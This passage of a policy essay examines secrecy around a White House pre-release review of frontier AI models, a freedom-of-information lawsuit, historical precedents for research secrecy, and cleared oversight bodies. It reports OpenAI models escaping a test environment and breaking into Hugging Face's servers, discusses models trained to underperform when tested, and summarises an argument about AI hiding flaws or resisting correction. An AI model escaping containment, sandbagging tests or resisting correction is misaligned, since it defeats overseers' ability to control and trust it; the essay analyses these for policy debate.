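According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had already sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with selected companies. Consulting the developers was sensible because they know the models best, but it meant that three of the companies under review had helped to write rules that smaller competitors could not read.

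The public knows the framework's contents only through people briefed on the White House meetings, whose accounts Protect Democracy summarises. They said that a covered model is a closed one whose advanced capabilities could endanger national security, although the framework apparently does not define this clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out a 30-day review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer's employees have restricted access, and the system logs who uses it. The limit on employees' access is one of the few parts of the framework that affect research, because developers often use a new model in their own work before they release it.

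The framework leaves out open models, which limits its protection. Open models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by only about half a year, so a dangerous ability reviewed in a closed model might soon appear in an open one that nobody in government has examined.

CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the chief executive, chose to mention it. He called the process "productive". A customer deciding whether to rely on another company's model cannot tell whether the government has tested it.

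The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July. It collects reports of flaws, many of them found with AI, and decides which to fix first. The press release left out the companies taking part, their terms and the programme's legal basis. But GOLD EAGLE relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to shield companies from liability for sharing information, and that protection was due to expire on 30 September. Congress therefore had some power to demand the terms before renewing it.

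### What the lawsuit produced

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent freedom-of-information requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau. It asked for the text of the framework and the clearinghouse's terms, the names of the companies involved, and the legal authority for both programmes. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

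The cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because its resources were limited, and no agency produced a record. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, asking the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. It argued that the records would soon lose much of their value because Congress was about to decide whether to renew the liability protection that GOLD EAGLE relied on. Developers were also releasing new models every few weeks or months, so with each delay another model went through a review that nobody outside could examine. Protect Democracy also pointed out that California's legislators were working on AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

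The Office of Science and Technology Policy soon released 132 pages. Gary Marcus (2026) reported on 15 September, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. Readers could see that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but very little else.

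According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), Protect Democracy narrowed its request that same day to the framework's text, the clearinghouse terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority. On 30 October the cyber office answered for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

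The figures of 132 and 60 pages seem to describe different sets of records. One agency released the 132 pages, with redactions, in response to the original request. The 60 pages came from all four agencies' response to the narrower request, and the government withheld them in full.

The government's index lists the withheld records and the exemptions it claims for each.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
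|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. The cyber office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified, and with the executive order, which describes only the benchmark as classified. Officials may have classified the framework later, which American rules have long allowed even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes responsibility for it. Or perhaps only a few details are classified, in which case the agencies should normally release the rest,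 but they replied that no part could reasonably be separated.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute tells agencies to withhold. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects the threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with officials. The Act could well cover a developer's report of a flaw, but it is much less obvious that it covers rules officials wrote themselves.

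Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtains from others. According to the index, the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. That is a reasonable ground for withholding some names, since a competitor would want such a list. It is also new public information about how partners were chosen. If they came from customer lists, a hospital or a volunteer software project that was not already a customer may have had no way to become a partner.

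Exemption 5 protects internal documents that the government could withhold in a lawsuit, such as advice to the president, lawyers' advice and discussions before a decision. It suits the draft executive order but suits the framework less well, because officials had finished the framework and discussed it with companies. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development, partly because the government had circulated it widely. If the court follows that decision, keeping the framework secret will depend mostly on whether its classification is valid.

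The government also gave the draft of 24 May as its record of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. Relying on a draft is odd, because both programmes were already operating. The index lists no other record on the subject, and none that sets out the clearinghouse's terms. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. The judge may read the withheld pages in private before deciding, and would then be one of the first people outside the administration and the companies to see them.

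### Government testers and the White House

The Commerce Department has a small division for assessing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect the center's staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about it.

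The center's weakness is harder to dispute. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has since been acting director. The center also stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

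Some people think a closer connection to the president would bring the center more money and influence. That may be true, and testers are of little use if nobody listens to them. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no written instruction for a judge or legislator to find. If the testers discover a serious flaw in a model that the president has just praised, officials who want to soften the conclusion may need only a phone call when nothing is published, but they have to do it in public when the testers publish their results on a fixed date.

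Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that government testers can publish findings on cyber capabilities. Its estimate of the gap between open and closed models showed how quickly the danger was spreading without revealing how to carry out an attack. The American center could do the same, though its role is unclear now that companies plan to hire auditors under a White House accord of September 2026.

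### The arguments over secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This argument is convincing for the tests themselves. A task that involves breaking into a particular control system reveals a weakness in that system, and perhaps what American spies can do with it. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because developers could prepare their models for them.

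A columnist at Semafor defended the government on different grounds. He wrote that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so officials had no finished system to hide, and he compared AI with aeroplanes in the 1920s. He argued that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He agreed that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and that people would not accept secret tests for medicines or cars.

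Mistakes are likely because the process is immature, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules. Officials could publish the framework as a draft and change it when it fails. Aviation history also supports the critics. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the US government to investigate flying accidents and make their causes public, when the industry was still young and people knew little about making it safe.

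Critics mostly accept that the tests should stay secret. They object to secrecy about who runs the review, what companies agree to and how officials choose partners, none of which would help anyone attack a computer if disclosed. Protect Democracy argues that companies left out of the programme cannot learn why, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

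The possibility of favouritism is serious because early access is valuable. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can find and fix flaws in its own software while theirs remains exposed. There is no public evidence that officials chose partners corruptly. But in August Judge Rita Lin ruled in a separate case that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The administration had banned the company's products across the government and called it a security risk after it refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Lin wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". After that ruling, it is reasonable to ask for more than officials' word that they choose partners fairly.

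Disclosures about a security failure in July 2026 showed how much outsiders could safely learn. OpenAI models undergoing internal tests had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, by 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. The government, however, would not publish seven pages of procedure, and Protect Democracy notes that the people working on this problem still cannot tell whether the government tests for it.

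### Public thresholds and classified tests

One compromise would be to publish the threshold and keep the tests classified. This would disclose more than Protect Democracy is seeking in its lawsuit, which covers only the procedures around the threshold.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar. A published regulation describes in general terms the armed attack that a nuclear power plant must be able to repel, but the commission keeps details of the attackers' numbers and weapons secret. Inspectors stage mock attacks, and the commission gives Congress a public summary of the results. Plant owners can therefore know what the law requires, and voters can know roughly how well the plants are doing, without terrorists learning how to beat a particular plant's guards.

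For AI, the government might announce that a model is covered if it can take over at least 60 of 100 simulated networks without human help, each with the defences of an ordinary hospital. A developer could then build similar networks and roughly estimate whether its model is covered before asking for a review. Foreign governments would learn that the United States worries about such models, but they could already have guessed that from Anthropic's public description of Mythos Preview.

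The threshold of 60 networks out of 100 means little unless we know how hard the networks are. Officials could make them easier or harder without changing the published threshold, and could treat one company differently from another. A model could also reach the threshold by chance. If it can take control of 55 per cent of all such networks, and each attempt is independent, it will still reach 60 on a test of 100 about 18 per cent of the time. On a test of 400 networks with the same 60 per cent threshold, the probability falls to about 2.5 per cent. A fair system would therefore need long tests, a right to a retest, and an independent expert with security clearance to check that every company faced networks of similar difficulty.

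A public threshold also gives developers a target to stay under. A company that wanted to avoid the review could train its model to do slightly worse on hacking tasks, or to do worse only when it seemed to be under test. Actually weakening the model would be a good result because it would make the model less dangerous. Faking weakness would hide the danger, and secret tests make this harder because the company cannot tell in advance exactly what it has to fake.

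On balance the compromise is much better than a secret threshold, but it would not affect how trusted partners are chosen, because that does not depend on a test score. The government would have to publish separate criteria for partners, such as whether they run essential services and can keep the model secure. It might reasonably delay publishing their names, because a thief could use the list to find the least secure copy. That reason no longer applies once the model is on general release, though some companies would still have commercial reasons to keep their customers' names private.

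### Authority, independence, appeal and expiry

The four questions asked earlier about a secret training run have different answers for each part of the review. An elected president authorised the classified benchmark in a published order, which is a reasonable start, although Congress did not vote on it. The same order announced the framework but did not say that its terms would be secret. Gutmann and Thompson would let a government hide the details of a policy that citizens had a chance to approve, but the framework's hidden details include the rules themselves. The June letter does worst on the four questions, because its legal authority was doubtful and the public learned of it from the company that received it.

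Few, if any, of the people who see the secret material appear to be independent. The NSA has its own uses for the models, the developers want to sell them, and the testers at the Commerce Department may now answer to the White House. Protect Democracy wrote in September that Congress had not seen the rules either. A closed briefing would not have let members discuss the rules with voters.

People harmed by the review have little chance to appeal. The executive order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Anthropic was large enough to negotiate its way out of the June controls, but a foreign engineer on its staff, or a hospital abroad using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its systems, had nobody to negotiate with. An organisation refused trusted partner status could not compare itself with those accepted, because it did not know who they were or what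 the criteria were.

The government's access to a model before release lasts at most 30 days, and the ban on foreign users lasted 18 days, but the secrecy has no time limit. The earliest of the 28 withheld messages about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five days before the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. It was still secret at the end of October, and the order sets no deadline for releasing it.

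## What secrecy costs science and safety research

The White House review left research papers alone. A lockdown would stop researchers from reading each other's work, and economists have measured how such secrecy affects later research. Their best evidence comes from the US Patent Office's secrecy orders.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, roughly one in 25. The orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other technologies. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the orders still in force. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this sudden end to study the orders' effects.

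Comparing secret inventions directly with published ones would be misleading, because officials chose important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret inventions more often than ordinary ones, despite the delay that secrecy caused. Gross therefore compared inventions kept secret for longer with those kept secret for less time. Secrecy orders delayed patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years on average, and those filed in 1945 hardly at all. He measured both groups against ordinary patents from the same year and technical class.

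Over the whole sample, longer secrecy made no clear difference to whether later patents cited an invention. But among firms without wartime research contracts, later patents were about 13 percentage points more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940, which had been kept secret longer. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years after the invention and then faded. Secrecy prevented some improvements that engineers would have made in those years, but it did not make them forget the inventions for good.

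The orders also changed what firms worked on. If half of a firm's wartime applications in a field were under secrecy orders, its chance of patenting in that field during any five-year period up to 1960 fell by roughly 12 to 15 percentage points compared with a firm that had almost none under orders. The drop was larger for small firms, while government research contractors showed no clear drop. The contractors had a customer for their secret work and could ask permission to show it to military suppliers.

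The secrecy seems to have worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied peacetime orders under the Invention Secrecy Act on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so they looked at the older patents that each secret invention had built on. They matched 505 of these with 1,244 others of the same age and technical class that had received the same number of citations up to the date of the order. If secrecy did no harm, new work should have continued to build on both groups at the same rate.

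When a secrecy order lasted more than three years, the older patents behind the secret invention received about 40 per cent fewer citations while it was in force, and the gap had not closed five years after it ended. The estimated loss is 29 per cent under a statistical model better suited to counts. Orders of less than a year had no detectable effect, which is reassuring about the method because patents at that time usually stayed unpublished for about two years anyway.

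As in the war, outsiders lost the most. Citations from firms without defence research contracts fell by 0.90, against an average of 1.26, while those from defence contractors fell by 0.60, against an average of 2.20. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also found no clear drop in citations from firms within 500 kilometres of the older patent's owner, but a large drop from firms further away, presumably because neighbours hear about each other's work without reading patents.

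The 40 per cent figure should not be applied to AI. Those orders lasted for years, whereas rivals tend to match a frontier model within months, so an AI secret has less time to delay later work. But AI researchers often post papers as soon as they finish them, so even a short period of secrecy denies others results they would otherwise have had. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also warn that their result may not apply to secrets that firms choose to keep, and most AI secrets today are of that kind. Gross notes that the fields with the most orders grew quickly before and after the war, so secrecy may have damaged particular lines of work without holding back a whole field.

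Knowing who lost is more useful than knowing the percentage. In a lockdown, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be like the wartime contractors, with a government customer and permission to see some of the secret work. University scientists and small companies would be in the position of those without such access. That might be tolerable if the only aim were to build better models, but it is much harder to accept for safety research, where outsiders are valuable partly because they did not build what they are judging.

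### A small group that judges its own work

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against training AGI in secret in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies usually tell the public about a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they fear a public backlash, rivals, and officials who might shut the project down.

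Only a few teams inside the company, kept separate from their colleagues for security, would know about the system. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system could be trusted. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to call in outside experts, because each one might leak the secret.

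Kokotajlo bases his case on a distinction between two kinds of flaw. Most flaws are easy to notice, and engineers fix them. But a system might also have a flaw that leads it to hide the problem or resist correction, and once the system is more capable than its makers and has access to everything they use, one such flaw could be catastrophic. The members of the silo would have to catch it before then. They would also be somewhat tempted to conclude that they had, since they approved the training methods and bad news would delay them. He thinks the most likely outcome is a system with aims its makers did not intend, run by people who believe it is safe.

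The formula for leaks also gives a rough idea of how much additional reviewers help. If each of 30 people in a silo has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. Adding 3,000 outsiders who are each a tenth as likely to notice it raises the chance above 95 per cent. These inputs are invented, and real reviewers are not independent, because people with the same training overlook the same things. But this problem is worse in the silo, where people also share an employer and a deadline. Outsiders who can only query a model also have less to leak than its engineers, because they have neither the weights nor the training method.

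In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to think that outsiders help safety more than capability. A developer who overestimates what a model can do soon finds out when it fails at a task, but one who overestimates how safe it is may not find out until something goes wrong. If developers are prone to optimism, it will distort their beliefs about safety most, so outside opinions are most useful on safety.

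Involving more researchers might not help much. Three thousand academics who can't see a model's inner workings might find many shallow problems and miss the deep one, and somebody would have to read all their reports. A silo could also use AI systems as reviewers, which would be cheaper than vetting more people, although a reviewer trained the same way might share the flaw it was looking for. Even if reviewers found a flaw, the people in charge might not act on it. Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, though they would hear from more people first.

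He used to oppose openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China will learn what is going on whether or not the American public does. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress, which supports his second point. His first point seems too strong, because OpenAI's release of o1 probably gave some direction to the laboratories that soon matched it.

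Bostrom explains that a closer race would leave developers less time for safety work. Suppose that a developer has a working system and needs another six months to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead can take the six months and still be ahead, but one with a four-month lead, roughly the present lead of closed models over open ones, has to choose between the safety work and staying ahead. Publishing its methods would shorten that lead further. Shared code could also spread a flaw to many systems, which would then fail in the same way.

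Bostrom concludes that openness about safety techniques is good, but that openness about algorithms and code becomes dangerous as very advanced AI gets close. Kokotajlo's compromise would let the public know what the best systems can do and let scientists study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. Their positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly over whether to announce capabilities. Bostrom thinks announcements would help the public prepare but might speed up the race, while Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate that risk.

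### When publication helps attackers

Kokotajlo worries mostly about accidents and abuse of power by insiders. The usual case for secrecy concerns deliberate misuse by outsiders, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains how to tell when publication makes such misuse worse. A paper helps an attacker only if he could not have found the result himself and is able to use it, and it helps a defender only if a remedy exists and can reach the people who need it.

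The case for disclosure is strong for software flaws. Attackers often find them unaided, so keeping them secret doesn't protect users for long. The software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks, and the fix removes the flaw completely and reaches users through an automatic update. Researchers therefore tend to warn the maker privately and publish later.

The case for publishing methods that make a virus more dangerous is much weaker. Few attackers could discover such a method themselves, so a paper helps them more. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine, and even when a vaccine exists, millions of people have to receive it. The case is weaker still for nuclear research because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

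Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research resembled software vulnerabilities less than many AI researchers assumed. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text, and critics replied with arguments borrowed from computer security. But misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detectors offer limited protection because attackers can run their output through a detector first and send only what gets past it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of publishing, such as helping outsiders see what laboratories are doing.

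A training method is a different case. On their account, the people who gain most from a publication are those who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. For a virus, that might be a competent biologist with a small laboratory. For a method that halves the cost of training a frontier model, it is a company or state with thousands of chips and a weaker research staff. An ordinary criminal cannot use the method. A hospital cannot use it to defend itself either, because no fix protects anyone against cheaper training. On security grounds alone, the method is probably better left unpublished, even if the harm is too slow and indirect to justify a court order under Stewart's test.

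Since 2020, one part of AI has become more like software security again. Models are now very good at finding flaws in programs, and the usual defence is to fix those flaws. News that a model can find them therefore helps defenders, while instructions for training such a model mostly help attackers. Anthropic's decision to publicise Claude Mythos Preview's abilities but restrict access to the model was about right.

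Publication is also the better choice for evidence of accidents. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, the remedy is to fix it, which other developers can do only if they know about it. A report that some training method produces deceptive models will be very useful to anyone about to adopt the method, and most criminals will have little use for it.

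Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone could use it, and say that a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Researchers in two fields have tried to answer that question together, though no law required them to.

### The cryptographers' bargain

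Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency did most of the cryptography research in the United States. Then university mathematicians began to publish on the subject. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after he and the university protested. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted an arrangement that would cause less trouble.

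The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought together a group of academics and an NSA lawyer to design one. In 1981 they proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and a committee of five would give an opinion on disputes. The NSA would choose two of its members and the president's science adviser would choose three. Authors could ignore the committee's opinion and publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraint would weaken research that civilians needed to protect their own data.

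The NSA let most papers through. The best-known exception came in 1989, when it asked Xerox not to publish two ciphers designed by its employee Ralph Merkle. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed, but a reviewer had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Researchers gradually used the review less as the field grew, though nobody formally abolished it. By the 1990s the dispute had moved to export licences, such as the one the State Department required Daniel Bernstein to get.

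The agency kept its own discoveries secret far longer. By 1974 it and IBM both knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and IBM stayed silent at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, rediscovered it and published it around 1990. The secrecy preserved an American advantage for about fifteen years. IBM had designed its own cipher to resist the attack, but designers who didn't know about it could not do the same, and the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable. AI developers who keep quiet about how a safety measure fails would similarly leave their competitors' customers exposed to failures that those competitors don't know to prevent.

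### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. More than half the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though the virus rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security experts, for advice. In December 2011 the panel, which had no power to give the journals orders, recommended that they publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

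The plan was to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, for instance to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, or for stopping those people from passing the details on. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February, mostly flu specialists, preferred to publish everything after a delay. In March the panel reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, after Fouchier had obtained his Dutch export licence. The restraint delayed publication by about six months and kept nothing back permanently.

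People still dispute whether the panel was right the second time, and the vote shows that its own members disagreed. The panel's procedure was still better than the cryptographers' bargain, in which the NSA reviewed papers that might spoil its own work. Most of the flu panel's members had no stake in the result, and the panel published its reasons so that others could criticize them. Its great weakness was that it saw the papers only after the experiments were over and Fouchier had already described his at a conference.

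A similar panel for AI would have to move much faster, because a six-month delay would outlast the lead it was meant to protect. The panel would also need to arrange in advance who may see the withheld parts, and it would have no power over developers, in China or elsewhere, who declined to take part. Still, holding up a few papers a year for a month or two would harm science very little compared with secrecy orders that last for years. An author who disagreed with the panel could say so and publish anyway.

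### How open frontier AI research is now

AI companies already withhold some research, but each decides for itself what to withhold, mostly in its own interest. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made papers harder to publish and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. An employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked one paper that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals, and another about weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to the company said it does not block papers on security weaknesses. If the employee was right, a rule meant to protect methods also suppressed evidence about safety, which an outside panel would have had little reason to withhold.

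*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 things a developer might disclose, from training data sources to whistleblower protections. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two disclose nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks.

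Scores fell partly because the index changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions and made several old ones stricter, and it did not score all the same companies. Among those scored in both years, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some of the decline is certainly real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing it had used to train its model but did not in 2025, though it remained one of the three most open companies.

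Only three of the index's 100 questions concern training methods, so it measures openness about research less than its name suggests. It does show that whether a company releases its models' weights is a poor guide to how open it is about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all let people download their models, averaged 30.

For safety research, the most worrying gaps are in what companies disclose about their tests. Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and that only some let outsiders examine a model before its release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test its model's abilities. A scientist who reads that a model scored 90 per cent therefore cannot tell whether it worked out the answers or had seen them before.

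## Oversight by legislators, judges and inspectors with access to secrets

An inspector who could search the training data could find out which it was without anyone having to publish it. Democracies already use cleared overseers of this kind, meaning legislators, judges, inspectors or auditors who may see secret material to check those who hold it. These overseers have caught some serious abuses by spies and weapons builders and missed others for years. Their powers vary widely.

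| Body | What it can demand | Whom it may tell | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977) | All atomic information held by any agency | Congress, though it could classify its own papers | Bills, spending, appointments and some official decisions |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Information on all intelligence activities | The public, if the whole chamber backs them | Spending and, in the Senate, appointments |
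| "Gang of Eight" congressional leaders | Notice of the most sensitive covert actions | Almost nobody | Nothing directly |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Whatever it needs to decide an application | The public, after officials remove secrets from its opinions | Surveillance that needs its approval |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | The agency's head and Congress | Nothing, though they can refer crimes to prosecutors |
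| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agencies' records on counter-terrorism | The president, Congress and the public | Nothing |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | The agencies' information, unless a minister refuses | The prime minister, then Parliament | Nothing |

### What the Church Committee found

For thirty years after the Second World War, Congress hardly supervised the intelligence agencies. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who sat on the committees responsible for the CIA, told the Senate in 1956 that there were things about it he would rather not know. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans in the United States, and the Senate set up an inquiry under Senator Frank Church.

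The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself. Three telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of private telegrams without any court order. Because the companies cooperated willingly, the arrangement never came before a judge. A voluntary arrangement between officials and AI developers could avoid court review in the same way.

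The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Congressional Research Service (2018) traces the present system to Church's inquiry and a parallel House inquiry under Otis Pike. Before these inquiries, legislators had lacked information mostly because they had not asked for it.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress had supervised nuclear weapons much more closely. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had 18 members, nine from each chamber, and every bill on atomic energy went through it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs and both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee usually had about 20 staff, when the law allowed most committees ten, and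 it could borrow experts from the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1951 the committee extensively used a power to block official decisions before they took effect, which the Supreme Court later held unconstitutional. By 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission needed Congress to authorise all its activities every year, in a bill that the joint committee wrote.

No congressional committee since has known as much about a secret programme. But nearly all the committee's members wanted more nuclear power and a bigger arsenal, and they used what they knew to press the Commission to move faster. H. L. Nieburg, writing in a political science journal in 1962, noted that the committee had received credit for the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. In the early years, the members generally defended the Commission when other legislators criticised it.

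The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also kept information from other legislators. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He joined the joint committee in 1971 to find out. A file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library on a later bill records that many members of Congress felt inadequately informed. The bill would have required the committee to report to them every year. In 1977, Congress repealed the committee's legal basis and required officials to inform the ordinary committees instead.

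The joint committee's weakness was its closeness to the agency, and more information would not have fixed this. An AI committee could easily develop the same weakness. Many legislators already believe that the United States must beat China to the most capable models, and a committee that attracted only those legislators would ask about delays in training runs more often than about safety.

### Briefings and records

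The intelligence committees inherited the right to be fully and currently informed. They can issue subpoenas and withhold money, and the Senate committee questions nominees. Either committee can vote to publish a secret, and if the president objects, the full House or Senate decides.

Legislators' staff have done best when they read an agency's records themselves. After 2009, investigators for the Senate Intelligence Committee went through more than six million pages of CIA documents on its interrogation of terrorism suspects. They concluded that the agency had misled the White House and Congress about how brutal its methods were and how little they had achieved. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, but the full report, more than ten times as long, stayed secret. The CIA disputed many of the findings. Its employees had also searched computers the investigators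 were using, and its director apologised for the search.

The CIA briefed a few congressional leaders on the interrogations starting in 2002, but it did not brief the full Senate committee until September 2006. Since 1980, the law has allowed presidents to limit notice of covert actions in "extraordinary circumstances" to the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on both intelligence committees. Since 2010, the president has had to give reasons in writing and, within 180 days, either inform the full committees or explain to them why not.

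Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* complain that the eight legislators cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with colleagues on their committees. The eight also cannot veto an operation. The CIA can begin one with money from a reserve fund that Congress tops up each year. The eight could later persuade the committees not to replenish the fund, but they would first have to tell the committees what the money was for.

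After a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without staff to consult. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The surveillance continued, even though Rockefeller had done roughly what supporters of restricted briefings say a leader with doubts can do, which is go straight to the president. He had at least some of the information but lacked the expertise to use it, and most legislators would be even less able to judge a new training method from a briefing.

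### A court that usually hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, is better placed to stop officials because they need its permission before they begin certain kinds of surveillance. Its judges also sit on ordinary federal courts, and they usually hear only from the government.

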